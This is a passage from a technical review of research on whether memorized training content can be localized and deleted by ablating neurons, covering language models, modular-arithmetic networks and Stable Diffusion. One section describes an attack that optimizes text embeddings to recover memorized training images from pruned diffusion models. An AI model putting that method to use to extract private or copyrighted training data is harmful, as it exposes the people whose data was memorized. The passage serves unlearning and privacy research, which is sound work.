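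### Telling imprecision from sharing

Neither reply settles whether related passages fail together because the methods are imprecise or because the model shares neurons among them. An experimenter could test this by planting two addresses in each of two versions of a model. Training would change a separate set of neurons for each address in one version, and the same set for both in the other. The experimenter would then use the method to choose neurons for the first address, ablate them, and test the second. If the second address failed even when the two were stored separately, the method would be imprecise. If it failed only when they shared neurons, the method would be precise enough to target one address when the two are stored separately, and the confusion in GPT2-XL would more likely reflect real sharing. The INJ benchmark can't answer this because it plants only one sentence in each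 model.

Planted addresses may not resemble naturally memorized ones, so a second test should use an ordinary model. It would run a search like BalancedSubnet for a single address, put some of the other memorized addresses in the protected set, and keep the rest for testing. If the model could still recall the test addresses after the target was deleted, that would show that earlier methods had missed a more specific set of neurons or weights. Failure would be weaker evidence, because the search might have missed such a set too. Searching over both neurons and individual weights would also help, since two addresses could share neurons but depend on different weights within them.

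Both tests need a control for general ability, because an ablation might harm other addresses by damaging the model's ability to write any address, memorized or not. *HUBBLE* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) provides suitable pairs of language models, some with 1 billion parameters and others with 8 billion. One model in each pair was trained on ordinary web text, and the other on the same text with insertions such as book passages, benchmark questions and invented biographies. The researchers chose at random how many times to insert each text, from 0 to 256.

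Because the assignment was random, the biographies that never appeared are a fair comparison for those that did. After ablating the neurons chosen for one biography, an experimenter could test the model on other memorized biographies, biographies it never trained on, and memorized passages from books. If the ablation hurt performance on unseen biographies as much as on memorized ones, the neurons would be involved in processing biographies in general. If it hurt performance only on memorized biographies, the neurons would be specific to recall but not to the target biography, and the protected search could then show whether a better choice of neurons was possible.

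The decision-margin objection also applies to text. After slight damage, a model may no longer recite a passage it barely memorized but still recite one it memorized thoroughly, even if both depend equally on the ablated neurons. Because the repetition counts are known, researchers could reduce this problem by comparing biographies that appeared equally often. Wei and colleagues recommend their models for unlearning research partly because the counts let researchers control for how strongly a model memorized each text.

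## Whether it matters how closely the item resembles other data

Maini and colleagues searched for the neurons behind mislabeled photographs, while much of the evidence that memorized content shares neurons with other content comes from ordinary prose. Both views could be right for the items studied. A wrong label contradicts the rest of the training data, so a network may have to store it separately. A passage of ordinary prose follows the same grammar as other text, so a model may recall it partly with neurons it uses for all prose. *Disentangling Sequence Memorization and General Capability in Large Language Models* similarly concludes that training does not isolate memorized sequences in specific neurons unless the sequences are highly atypical.

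This proposal can mean two things. Group separation means that some neurons support memorization but not general ability, so ablating them removes all the memorized items at once and leaves the rest of the model intact. Single-item separation means that different memorized items use different neurons. A network can have group separation without single-item separation. Suppose ten neurons store 1,000 memorized wrong answers and do nothing else. Ablating all ten would remove every wrong answer and harm nothing else, but ablating any one of them might damage hundreds of those answers. Deleting a single chosen item therefore requires both kinds of separation.

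### Ordinary stories and random canaries

Ghosal and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They trained the same kind of model on two versions of a dataset, each with 20,000 children's stories that appeared once. One version also had 100 ordinary stories that appeared 128 times each. The other had 100 stories that were repeated as often, but each had a canary, a random sequence of tokens, attached to it. The researchers scored neurons with Hard Concrete, which they call pruning, and with Integrated Gradients, then ablated varying shares of the highest-scoring neurons in each layer. They measured forgetting by the rise in loss on the repeated text, and damage by the rise in loss on new stories.

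The ablations raised the loss on both kinds of repeated text, so the methods had some success locating it. Hard Concrete was not very effective at removing either kind, and it did more damage to the model when the repeated text was ordinary. Integrated Gradients generally did less damage. It was highly effective on the canaries but much less so on the ordinary stories. Since the two datasets differed almost only in the kind of text repeated, this supports the proposal.

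However, measuring forgetting by the rise in loss favors canaries. A model has a loss near zero on any text it has memorized, but its loss after complete forgetting depends on how predictable the text is. If a canary's tokens were drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of 50,000, the loss after complete forgetting would be about 10.8 per token, while for a story it might be about 2. A rise of 1.5 would then mean that the model had lost three quarters of what it had memorized about the story, but only 14% of what it had memorized about the canary. Comparing these fractions would be fairer than comparing the rises. This problem doesn't affect comparisons of the damage to new stories, as long as the ablations are the same size.

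The experiment may also exaggerate how much ordinary passages overlap with general ability. The 100 repeated stories made up 12,800 of the 32,800 sequences in the training data, or 39%, so the model probably learned a lot of its general English from them. A model trained without the repeated stories did worse on new stories. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) calls an example's effect on the model's predictions for other examples cross-influence, and contrasts it with the effect on predictions for the example itself, which Feldman's memorization score measures. If deletion means matching a model that never trained on the item, it should undo the cross-influence too. A perfect deletion might therefore also cause some of the damage that Ghosal and colleagues measured. A single passage in a large model's training data would normally have much less cross-influence.

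The repeated ordinary stories also came from the same collection as the new stories used to measure damage, whereas the canaries did not resemble those new stories. The ordinary stories may have been harder to remove because they are natural language, or only because they are children's stories. Training the model on 100 repeated legal documents instead would help distinguish these explanations. If the researchers could remove those documents with little damage to the model's performance on children's stories, the important factor would be how closely an item resembles the text one wants to keep.

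The number of repetitions could also matter. Both kinds of text appeared 128 times, and Eichin and colleagues found that updates from other data interfere with heavily repeated passages but, on average, not with rarer ones. An ordinary passage that appears only a few times might be easier to separate than these stories were.

Even if the comparison is fair, it only tests whether memorized items can be separated from the model's general ability. If Integrated Gradients chose neurons that help the model whenever it processes random tokens, ablating them would erase all 100 canaries and leave new stories unharmed, which would count as complete success on both of the researchers' measures. To test whether one canary can be separated from the others, the researchers would have to ablate the neurons chosen for it and measure the loss on the other 99, which they do not report.

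Ghosal and colleagues also tracked the losses on repeated and new stories during training. The two losses fell at the same time, whereas networks trained with some wrong labels often memorize those labels in a separate phase. The researchers take the simultaneous fall as a sign that memorization and general ability are closely linked. But as a model gets better at English, its loss falls on every story, including the repeated ones, so the two losses would fall together at first even if it memorized nothing. The gap that opens between them is the sign of memorization. A model could also learn two things at the same time and store them in different neurons.

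### Wrong answers to arithmetic problems

Arithmetic allows a stricter test of group separation, because researchers know the rule the network should learn and can recognize the neurons that compute it. Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To grok or not to grok*, trained a network with one hidden layer of 500 neurons to add numbers modulo 97, where totals start again from 0 after 96, so 90 + 10 gives 3. They used half of the 9,409 possible problems for training and assigned random answers to 35% of those. Without measures to discourage memorization, the network learned nearly all the wrong answers and still solved nearly all new problems correctly.

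Each neuron in this network has one weight for every possible first number, one for every second number and one for every answer. In neurons that compute the rule, each of these three lists of weights forms a regular wave as the numbers go from 0 to 96. Doshi and colleagues measured this regularity with the inverse participation ratio,

$$\mathrm{IPR}=\frac{\sum_k |\tilde x_k|^4}{\big(\sum_k |\tilde x_k|^2\big)^2},$$

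where $\tilde x_k$ is the strength of the wave with frequency $k$ in one list of weights. The ratio is 1 if a single frequency accounts for the whole list and 1/97 if all frequencies are equally strong. A neuron's score is the average over its three lists.

The neurons' scores formed two clusters, one high and one low. When the researchers removed neurons one at a time, starting with the lowest-scoring, the network steadily lost the wrong answers it had memorized but stayed accurate on correctly labeled and new problems. When they started with the highest-scoring neurons, the network lost its ability to solve new problems but still gave the memorized wrong answers. Measures that discourage memorization also affected the two clusters differently. With weight decay, which pushes weights toward zero during training, the low-scoring neurons almost disappeared, and the network gave the true answers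 even to problems it had only seen with wrong ones.

This is strong evidence for group separation, since the removals worked in both directions. But the wrong answers can't each have had their own neuron, because there were about 1,600 wrong answers and only 500 neurons. Different answers could still depend on different combinations of neurons. The steady decline in accuracy isn't evidence either way, because it would look much the same whether each removal erased a few answers completely or weakened all of them slightly.

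### Splitting a network into two parts

The inverse participation ratio is useful only if the rule is known to produce waves, and no such pattern is known for language in general. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, proposed a score that does not require knowing the rule. They trained networks with up to 4,097 hidden neurons, mostly on addition modulo 113, and defined the strength of neuron $m$ as

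$$\mathrm{Str}_m=\|w_m\|_\infty\,\phi\big(\|u_m\|_\infty+\|v_m\|_\infty\big).$$

Here $u_m$, $v_m$ and $w_m$ are the neuron's weights for the first number, the second number and the answer, $\phi$ is the nonlinear function, and $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ means the largest absolute value in the list. The strength estimates the most the neuron could contribute to any answer. If the largest absolute values are 2, 3 and 0.5 and $\phi$ leaves positive numbers unchanged, the strength is 0.5 × (2 + 3) = 2.5.

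Liu and Lu expected strong neurons to serve the rule and weak ones to serve memorization, and they divided each network accordingly.

1. Rank all the neurons by strength.
2. Starting with the strongest, add neurons one at a time and measure accuracy on correctly labeled problems outside the training set. The set with the highest accuracy is the generalizing part.
3. Starting with the weakest, add neurons until the set reproduces the wrong training answers with an accuracy above a chosen threshold. This set is the memorizing part.

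When the network was wide enough, the two parts did not overlap. The memorizing part reproduced the wrong answers up to the threshold, as the procedure requires. The generalizing part was more accurate on new problems than the whole network, especially when few training answers were wrong, but the improvement was limited. For addition, ranking by the inverse participation ratio worked about as well as ranking by strength. For multiplication, where the rule does not produce waves in the same way, ranking by strength still helped, but ranking by the ratio did not noticeably help.

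The lack of overlap shows that the weakest neurons are sufficient to reproduce the wrong answers, but not that they are necessary, because the stronger neurons could hold much of the same information.

Liu and Lu obtained far better results by splitting each neuron instead of choosing between neurons. In every neuron, they found the strongest frequency in its answer weights and kept only that frequency in all three lists. Even when 80% of the training answers were wrong, the filtered network solved nearly all new problems. The discarded parts of the weights, run as a separate network, kept much of the ability to reproduce wrong answers and contributed little on new problems. So the unfiltered network had learned the rule, but its memorized answers kept it from applying the rule reliably.

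Applying the filter only to the generalizing part worked less well than applying it to the whole network, so the neurons outside that part also carried some of the rule. A single neuron can therefore contain both a regular wave that helps compute the rule and irregular weights that help recall wrong answers, and ablating it removes both. In these networks, a group of memorized answers can largely be separated from the rule, but choosing whole neurons is a poor way to do it.

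Liu and Lu applied a similar filter to a small transformer, keeping only the 20 strongest frequencies in its output layer, and the effect was more modest. Accuracy on the wrong training answers fell from 100% to 36.8%, while accuracy on correctly labeled training problems fell only to 98.1%. Accuracy on new problems rose from 76.8% to 87.8%.

These results are compatible with those of Doshi and colleagues, whose network solved nearly all new problems before they removed anything. Their removals only had to preserve that ability, whereas Liu and Lu wanted removal to recover an ability that the wrong answers had hidden, which is a harder test. The networks also differed in their nonlinear functions, their size and how much of the data was wrong.

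Unlike the network with 500 neurons, Liu and Lu's widest networks had enough neurons to store each wrong answer separately. These networks mostly used ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zero. Suppose a neuron's input weights are +1 for one particular first number and one particular second number, and −1 for all the others. The neuron outputs 2 for that pair and 0 for every other pair, so it could store one wrong answer without affecting the rest. A network with 4,097 neurons has about two for each wrong answer when 30% of the training answers are wrong. But Liu and Lu removed neurons only in groups, and their results don't show whether training produces any neurons of this kind.

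### Errors built on the rule

In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) studied individual wrong answers more closely. They trained a small four-layer transformer on 40,000 additions of four-digit numbers, 5% of them with wrong sums. Every digit of a wrong sum differed from the true one, so the network could not get any part of it by adding correctly.

The network learned the rule first. For a while it gave the true sums for problems that had wrong answers in the training data, although it had never seen those sums. It began to give the memorized answers only after about 5,000 training steps. Du and colleagues could therefore run the same problem through the final network and a version from before memorization, and compare each neuron's activation in the two.

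To find out which differences mattered, they used activation patching. They ran the final network on a memorized problem but replaced one neuron's activation with its value in the earlier network. They measured the effect on the first digit of the memorized answer with

$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{\ell_{\text{patched}}-\ell_{\text{corrupt}}}{\ell_{\text{clean}}-\ell_{\text{corrupt}}}.$$

Each $\ell$ is the average score that the network gives to that digit. The clean run uses the final network unchanged, and the corrupt run replaces all its feed-forward activations with those from a different problem. A faithfulness of 1 means that the patch did not change the score, and 0 means that the patch lowered it as much as replacing all those activations. If the clean score is 12, the corrupt score is 2 and the patched score is 4.5, faithfulness is 0.25.

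One of the problems was 3536 + 4028, which the network had memorized as 6108 instead of 7564. Before memorization, the most influential neuron was active when the sum was between 2,000 and 4,000 or between 7,000 and 9,000. In the final network it still followed roughly the same pattern, but its activation on this problem had dropped from 2.07 to 0.18. Without that support for the true answer, the network could output 6108. Du and colleagues found similar changes for other memorized problems and call them outlier heuristics, meaning that neurons keep their general pattern but respond differently to particular inputs.

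They then replaced the activations of a whole feed-forward layer at once. In the higher layers, restoring the values from before memorization sharply reduced recall of the wrong answers and only slightly affected new problems. As a control, they inserted activations from another memorized problem. Even this had only a mild effect in the lower layers, so those layers mattered less for recalling the wrong answers or solving new problems.

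The layer experiment separates memorized answers as a group from the rule, but it does this by restoring earlier activations, not by ablation. Ablating the influential neuron, or setting it to zero, would hardly change the answer to 3536 + 4028, because the neuron is already almost inactive on that sum. Recovering the true sum would require increasing its activation. Ablation would also remove the neuron's contribution to thousands of other sums on which it is still active. Zero-Out, Activations and Integrated Gradients would probably all miss this neuron, because they score a neuron by its current contribution, while the memorized answer depends on a contribution that is missing.

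The patching also doesn't locate the weights that store the exception. The weights that make the network suppress the neuron for this problem but not for similar ones could be the neuron's incoming weights or weights in earlier layers. The experiment doesn't test single-item separation either, because changing an activation during one run can't affect the answer to any other problem. Testing that would require changing the weights until the network forgot 6108, then checking whether it still gave the other wrong sums.

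These findings also weaken the timing argument about repeated stories. The addition network memorized its wrong answers in a separate, later phase, but it did so by adjusting neurons that already computed the rule. If separate phases of learning can use the same neurons, then two losses falling at the same time is not a good guide to whether neurons are shared.

Du and colleagues found more evidence of sharing in a second task, with questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" If Adam's mentor is Drew and Drew has a crush on Helen, the network must identify Drew to answer "Helen." A network that has memorized a wrong answer does not need to identify Drew. But when they removed information about the intermediate person from the network's activations, its recall of memorized wrong answers fell substantially, though less than its accuracy on new questions.

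They also mapped which connections between attention heads and feed-forward layers mattered for each kind of answer. Memorized wrong answers used most of the connections that correct answers used, plus others. These maps average over many problems, so they show that wrong answers as a group share connections with the rule. Two wrong answers could still depend on different connections.

### Unusual inputs and unusual answers

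Du and colleagues found that the network recalled wrong sums with the neurons that compute the rule, even though a wrong sum is as much an exception as a mislabeled photograph. So the simple version of the proposal, that odd items separate easily, doesn't hold in general. A better version would distinguish unusual inputs from unusual answers. The problem 3536 + 4028 looks like any other addition, and only the answer is odd. A canary also has an unusual input, with distinctive features that the model can use for recall. This agrees with the theoretical argument that training tends to reuse general features, since it can reuse more of them when an item's input resembles the rest of the data.

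By this reasoning, a cat mislabeled "truck" should be hard to separate from other cats, because only its label is unusual. Maini and colleagues had to remove few neurons, but this does not refute the reasoning, since a small decision margin could explain the low number even if those neurons also served other images.

How easily a single memorized item can be separated from the others may depend on how much the memorized items resemble one another. Suppose a network has memorized labels for many images of pure noise as well as for photographs. The noise images have little in common with the photographs but may have a lot in common with each other, and the network could then use the same features to recall many of them. In that case, the noise images would be easy to separate from the photographs as a group but hard to separate from one another.

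Private data such as a phone number could be easy to separate from ordinary prose, because the digits are about as unpredictable as a canary. But phone numbers share a format and tend to appear in similar sentences, so a model might recall many of them with the same neurons. The mailing addresses that failed together in GPT2-XL fit this pattern.

The canary experiment could test this idea with a small change. Some canaries could consist of random digits, some of random letters and some of random common words, all repeated equally often. The experimenter would ablate the neurons chosen for one digit canary and measure the loss on all the other canaries. If resemblance between memorized items makes them hard to separate, the loss should rise more on the other digit canaries than on the letter or word canaries, even if it doesn't change on ordinary stories.

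## Whether switching neurons off removes the item

If a model no longer recalls an item from the usual prompt after an experimenter ablates the neurons chosen for it, the ablation may have removed the item. It may also have only blocked that prompt from retrieving it, in which case another input could still do so. Researchers have tested this most directly on text-to-image models, because an optimizer can search for an input that makes the model generate one particular image.

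### How a prompt steers an image

A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes some of it at each of several dozen steps until an image is left. A text encoder turns the prompt into an embedding, a large table of numbers, and cross-attention layers feed this into the unfinished image by computing

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right)V,\qquad Q=zW_Q,\quad K=yW_K,\quad V=yW_V.$$

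Here $z$ is the model's internal representation of the unfinished image, $y$ is the embedding, the three $W$s are tables of weights, and $d$ is a scaling factor. The first part determines how much each piece of text affects each region of the image, and $V$, the output of the "value layer", determines what the text contributes. At every step the model also makes a prediction without the prompt and exaggerates the difference between this prediction and the one with the prompt.

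Most prompts produce different images when the starting noise changes, but a memorized prompt produces nearly the same image every time. Most of the experiments use Stable Diffusion v1.4 and 500 memorized captions from its training data. For 112 of these captions, the model reproduces the training image almost exactly (verbatim memorization). For the other 388, it reproduces only part of the image, such as the background or layout (template memorization).

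### Tracing a copy to a few neurons

*Finding NeMo* traced many of these copies to a few neurons, and some to just one. Its method, NeMo, searches seven value layers in the earlier part of the network and counts each entry of $V$ as a neuron. To measure copying quickly, it runs only the first denoising step from ten different starting points and compares the results, because a memorized prompt already moves all ten toward the same picture at that step.

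1. Record each neuron's average activation $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ on ordinary prompts.
2. Run the memorized prompt and calculate $z=(a-\mu)/\sigma$ for each neuron, where $a$ is its activation. Ablate every neuron for which $z$ is above 5 or below −5.
3. If the first steps are still too similar, lower the limit by 0.25, add the most active neurons in each layer, and try again. Stop when they are about as varied as those for ordinary prompts.
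4. Switch the ablated neurons back on one layer at a time, and then one neuron at a time. Keep a neuron on the list only if restoring it brings the copying back.

The last step cut the median number of neurons on the list from 26.5 to 4 for verbatim prompts and from 674.5 to 21 for template prompts. Because it restores neurons while the others are still off, it also finds pairs of neurons that can replace each other, which Zero-Out misses.

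Switching off five or fewer neurons was enough to stop the model from reproducing the training image for two thirds of the verbatim prompts, and a single neuron was enough for 28 of them, or a quarter. Switching off the chosen neurons lowered the typical similarity between the generated image and the training image from 0.83 to 0.09, on a scale where 1 means identical. Switching off the same number of random neurons in the same layers lowered it only to 0.80. The images still matched their prompts about as well as before, and the quality of other images hardly changed even with 750 neurons switched off.

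The method worked less well on template prompts, about a third of which involved 50 neurons or more. For a few prompts, mostly template ones, NeMo listed over 100 neurons, and the copying continued even with all of them switched off.

Even when only a few neurons are involved in reproducing a memorized item, they can also be involved in reproducing others. One neuron in the first value layer was involved in copying several pictures of people, and another in copying several podcast covers. Together they accounted for 17% of the verbatim prompts, or about 19 images. Ablating the first neuron to delete one portrait would also stop the model from copying other portraits. This resembles the mailing addresses that failed together in GPT2-XL, except that here a single neuron has the effect.

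The researchers describe these neurons as triggering the copying, which other parts of the network then carry out. The model's design supports this description, because a value layer receives only the text embedding and never the unfinished image. Its neurons can therefore pass on a signal about the prompt but can't generate the image.

### Weights that many copies share

Chavhan, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), in *Memorized Images in Diffusion Models share a Subspace that can be Located*, looked in the feed-forward layers instead, which do process the image. They adapted Wanda, a method for shrinking language models by removing unimportant weights. It scores the weight $W_{ij}$, which connects hidden neuron $j$ to output $i$, by

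$$S_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\cdot\|h_j\|_2,$$

where $\|h_j\|_2$ is the overall size of neuron $j$'s activations on a set of prompts. A large weight on an inactive neuron scores low, and so does a tiny weight on a very active one. Wanda normally removes the lowest-scoring weights. Chavhan and colleagues did the opposite. They ran ten memorized prompts, took the top 1% of weights for each output, and kept those that also scored higher than they did on an empty prompt. They collected these weights over the early denoising steps and set them all to zero.

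Chavhan and colleagues repeated the pruning with ten different groups of ten prompts and found largely the same weights each time. Each of the ten pruned models also copied less when given memorized prompts from outside its own group, and general image quality stayed close to normal. They concluded that memorized images share one small region of the weights.

The success on other prompts is good evidence that the weights matter to copying in general. The overlap is weaker evidence, because the selection compares memorized prompts only with an empty one. Some of the shared weights might respond strongly to any text, and groups of ordinary prompts might have selected many of the same ones.

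They also tested whether an extraction attack would still work after pruning. They fine-tuned the model on a small image collection in which 100 images appeared 50 times each, then generated 50 images from each prompt and looked for near-identical results. The attack found 8 memorized images before pruning, which is a small number, and none afterward. It also used only prompts, so it could not reveal content that the model would produce from some other input.

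Ten prompts were enough to suppress hundreds of images, so even if the pruning removes everything it seems to, the method cannot delete one image and keep the rest.

### Bringing the images back

Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Dori*, tested both methods with inputs other than the original prompts. All five researchers behind NeMo took part. Instead of looking for new words, they adjusted the numbers in the text embedding directly. Starting from the embedding of the original prompt, they repeatedly applied

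$$y\leftarrow y-\eta\,\nabla_y\big\|\varepsilon-\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t,y)\big\|^2 .$$

Here $x_t$ is the memorized image with random noise $\varepsilon$ added, $t$ sets the amount of noise, $\varepsilon_\theta$ is the pruned model's estimate of that noise, and $\eta$ is the step size. The objective is the same as in ordinary training, but each step updates the input embedding and leaves the weights fixed. In language models, researchers had restored personal data by training the weights further. Each step uses fresh noise, so the embedding has to reproduce the image from any starting noise.

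They counted an image as reproducible if at least one of ten attempts was nearly identical to it. The table gives the percentage of verbatim images that were reproducible after different numbers of steps. The last column is a control in which they tried to make the unpruned model generate training images it had not memorized.

| Steps | After NeMo | After Wanda | Images not memorized |
|---|---|---|---|
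| 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 73 | 2 | 0 |
| 10 | 79 | 18 | 0 |
| 25 | 94 | 49 | 0 |
| 50 | 99 | 73 | 2 |
| 100 | 100 | 86 | 8 |
| 150 | 99 | 91 | 25 |

The standard test used 50 steps, which raised the reproducible share from 20% to 99% after NeMo and from 0% to over 70% after Wanda. The main results list 72% for Wanda and 0% for the control, slightly below the detailed figures in the table. Results were similar for 32 memorized images in Stable Diffusion v2.0, where the test brought back all of them after NeMo and 53% after Wanda.

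Stronger pruning did not solve the problem. Kowalczuk and colleagues ran NeMo again on the embeddings they had found, searched for new ones, and repeated this for five rounds. NeMo soon blocked every embedding it was given, but each new search still found embeddings that reproduced at least 99% of the images. Removing 10% of the weights with Wanda, instead of 1%, reduced the share of reproducible images to 1%, but FID, which measures distance from real images, rose from 14.4 in the unpruned model to 37.3. The damage was worse for prompts that reworded the memorized captions, so the pruning harmed the model's ability to generate the same subjects in new ways.

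### Whether the embedding supplies the image

Optimizing an embedding to produce a target image could write a description of that image into the embedding, because the optimizer uses the image at every step. The model would then only be following the description. The embedding is large enough to hold one, since it has 59,136 numbers and the compressed form in which the model handles an image has only 16,384. In 1,000 optimization steps, Kowalczuk and colleagues made the model reproduce all of 100 ordinary photographs that it had not memorized. Getting an image out of a pruned model this way therefore doesn't show that the model still stores it.

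They base their answer on how quickly the images can be reproduced. Memorized images took about 10 steps to reproduce reliably, while photographs that the model had not memorized took about 500. Pictures that the model itself had generated from ordinary captions still took about 200 steps, although they should be especially easy because the model can already draw them.

After NeMo's pruning, a single adjustment step brought back 73% of the memorized images but made unmemorized images no more similar to their targets. One small adjustment could hardly have supplied all those pictures, so most of their content must have come from the pruned model.

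For Wanda, the case is good but less clear. The images took longer to return, and after 50 steps their average similarity to the originals was 0.76, not far above the cutoff of 0.70. The unmemorized images had reached 0.48 by then, so some of the similarity came from the optimization. Wanda may have removed part of the content or made it harder to reach, and we can't tell which from the share of reproducible images. But half the images came back within about 25 steps, which is much closer to 10 than to 500.

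The control used the unpruned model, whereas the images in question came from pruned models. This probably doesn't matter, because removing weights is unlikely to make a model easier to steer toward an arbitrary picture. The choice of images may matter more, because many memorized images are podcast covers or product pictures, which could be easier to reproduce than typical photographs even for a model that never trained on them. The best control would be a second model trained without the memorized images, as in Feldman's definition, and pruned in the same way. If that model also needed about 500 steps to reproduce them, the difference could only come from training on the images.

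The same comparison gives a better standard for deletion than whether an image can come back, since any image can with enough steps. A model that has really lost an image should need as many steps to produce it as a model that never trained on it. By this standard, NeMo deletes almost nothing. Kowalczuk and colleagues point out that the remaining difference in steps could even reveal that a given image was in the training data.

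Pruning may still be useful. The researchers also tried an existing attack that searches for actual words instead of arbitrary numbers, and it failed to bring back any image after either kind of pruning. A stronger attack might succeed, but a company that only lets users type prompts would get some protection from NeMo. The protection is much weaker if the company publishes the weights, because anyone can then feed the model an embedding that no text would produce.

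### Many routes to one image

Kowalczuk and colleagues go further and argue from three kinds of evidence that the model does not store a memorized image in any small set of weights.

Their first experiment was on the embeddings. For one memorized image, they started the search from 100 random points, and all 100 searches succeeded within 50 steps. Most of the resulting embeddings had stayed near their starting points, and on average they were farther apart than the starting points had been.

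They then fed the 100 embeddings to the model and compared its activations during the first denoising step. In the layers that NeMo and Wanda search, the activations differed from one another about as much as those for 100 different memorized images.

Finally, they ran NeMo and Wanda separately on each embedding to see whether each method would choose the same weights every time. They measured agreement as the number of weights in both selections divided by the number in either. For Wanda, agreement was below 0.6 in most layers. For NeMo, it was about 0.6 in the first layer and above 0.8 elsewhere, but the high values are misleading because a layer in which NeMo chose nothing counted as perfect agreement. For both methods, the selections for two embeddings of the same image agreed about as much as the selections for prompts of two different images.

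These results show that a model can produce one image through many routes, but the image could still be stored in one place. Suppose any of 100 neurons that respond to text can activate a later neuron, Z, and only Z makes the model draw a certain picture. The original prompt activates the first of the 100, so ablating that neuron stops the prompt from working. An optimizer then finds an embedding that activates another of the 100. The successful embeddings would be scattered and would produce different activations in the text-reading layer, so a method that searched that layer would select a different neuron each time. But ablating Z would remove the picture for every input.

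Real models are surely messier than this, and the same observations would arise if the content were spread over the whole network, so they don't show whether the content is localized. The activations in the value layers are especially uninformative. Since $V=yW_V$ depends only on the embedding, embeddings that are far apart will nearly always produce different values, whatever image the model generates.

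Activations in other layers might be more informative. In layers that work directly on the image, activations differed clearly more between memorized images than between different embeddings for one image, and the gap widened deeper in the network. This could happen if separate routes to an image merged into the same later computations. It could also happen simply because the model was starting to generate the same picture, as Kowalczuk and colleagues explain it.

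The agreement between selected weights is also high relative to chance. Two random selections of 1% of the weights would have an agreement of about 0.005, so a value of 0.5 would be a hundred times higher. Chavhan and colleagues had treated heavy overlap between different prompts as evidence of a shared location, while Kowalczuk and colleagues treat incomplete overlap between embeddings for one image as evidence against a location. The two findings are compatible if Wanda selects weights that serve many memorized images and few that are specific to one. That would rule out using Wanda to delete a single image, but it would not mean that the content is spread throughout the network.

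Repeating NeMo for five rounds is also inconclusive, because every round searched the value layers again, and switching off neurons there can only block routes from the text. The heavy Wanda pruning is more relevant, since it removed weights that process the image. As the share of removed weights rose from 1% to 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10%, the reproducible share fell from 73% to 54, 32, 17, 8 and 1%. The content may lie in several percent of these weights, which ordinary pictures also need, or the damaged model may have become unable to draw any picture precisely. Counting the steps the damaged model needs for unmemorized images would help distinguish these explanations.

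Testing for a shared storage site would require a different search. The experimenter could find many embeddings that reproduce one image, use half of them to identify weights in the image-processing layers whose removal stops the copying, and then test the other half. If removing a small set of weights also stopped the second half from reproducing the image, and left other memorized images alone, that would be good evidence of local storage. *Finding NeMo* reported that ablating neurons in the convolutional layers failed to stop copying, but backup copies or content spread across many weights could each explain that. Kowalczuk and colleagues acknowledge that parts of the network they did not examine closely could still show signs of locality.

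### Retraining the whole model

Having given up on pruning, Kowalczuk and colleagues trained the model to stop responding to the new embeddings.

1. Generate substitute images by giving the memorized prompts to a model pruned with NeMo. These show similar subjects but are not copies.
2. For each memorized image, find an embedding that makes the current model reproduce it.
3. Train all the weights so that this embedding leads to a substitute image instead, and train on ordinary images and captions at the same time to preserve general ability.
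4. Repeat with new embeddings, starting some searches from the original prompt and others from random numbers.

Five passes through the 112 verbatim images take about two and a half hours on one graphics processor. Afterward, the standard test brought back only 2% of those images. FID improved slightly, from 14.4 to 13.6. The modified model's images scored lower than the original model's on two automatic measures of how much people would like them, but further training on ordinary images closed most of that gap without bringing back the memorized images.

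This result is much better than pruning's, but it depends on the strength of the test. When the search started from random numbers and ran for 100 steps instead of 50, it recovered 29% of the images. Searches for unmemorized images recovered 8%, although they started from captions. Training against 100-step embeddings from the beginning lowered the 29% to 5%. So the method mainly protects against searches about as strong as those used in training, and the standard version probably left some of the content in the network.

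Kowalczuk and colleagues take this method's success as evidence that memorization is spread throughout the model. But retraining differed from pruning in two ways, because it could alter every weight and it used many different embeddings for each image, whereas pruning normally used one prompt. Results from SISS, an existing unlearning method, suggest that the variety of embeddings matters. SISS can also change all the weights of the image-generating network, but it doesn't train against optimized embeddings, and the test still brought back 39% of the images after SISS was used.

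They also tried LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that takes less compute, but it failed even after 50 passes. They see this as further evidence that removal needs changes to the whole model. However, LoRA restricts the mathematical form of the changes while still adjusting whole layers. Its failure is therefore only weak evidence about whether changing a small set of weights would have been enough. A more direct test would be to run the successful procedure on 1% of the weights, once with a selected set and once with a random one. Even success with the selected set would not prove that those weights stored the images, because Lee and colleagues found that language models could suppress an answer equally well through weights that had never stored it.

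### A few attention heads

Lian, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads*, take the local view. A cross-attention layer consists of several heads, each with its own attention map, which records how strongly each region of the image draws on each piece of text. For every head they compared the map $A^c$ that the model computes with the prompt and the map $A^u$ without it, using

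$$S=1-\frac{\langle A^c,A^u\rangle}{\|A^c\|\,\|A^u\|}.$$

The score is 0 if the prompt leaves the attention map unchanged, and it rises as the map changes more. With memorized prompts, a few heads in the first four cross-attention layers scored much higher than the rest, while scores were more even with ordinary prompts.

Switching off the three highest-scoring heads in each of these four layers greatly reduced copying. Switching off the three lowest-scoring heads did almost nothing, and switching off three random heads had a moderate effect. But switching off a whole head also discards useful information about the prompt, so Lian and colleagues developed a gentler method. They take the difference between a head's output with and without the prompt, then subtract the part of the output that points in that direction.

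Over all 500 prompts, this reduced the average similarity to the training images from 0.51 to 0.16. A score for how well the images matched their prompts fell from 0.30 to 0.26. Fully ablating the same heads reduced copying equally but gave a slightly lower match score, 0.25. Treating all 16 layers lowered the similarity to 0.07, but the match score dropped to 0.17, and the images no longer showed much of what the prompts asked for. On 500 ordinary prompts, the gentler version hardly changed the results.

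The chosen heads contained 61% of the neurons that NeMo had identified for the same prompts, and 77% of those in the first four layers. Stable Diffusion v1.4 has eight heads in each of these layers, so three random heads would contain about 38% of the neurons. The 77% overlap is therefore only about twice the chance level. The two methods also aren't independent, because both measure unusual effects of the prompt in the same cross-attention layers. Their results could overlap because both detect how the prompt triggers the copying, even if neither locates where the model stores the image.

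Lian and colleagues' own explanation fits this reading. They suggest that the early layers act as "semantic routing bottlenecks", where the text first sets the subject and layout, and later layers fill in the rest. If so, the heads control access to the memorized image, and the paper's title overstates its results.

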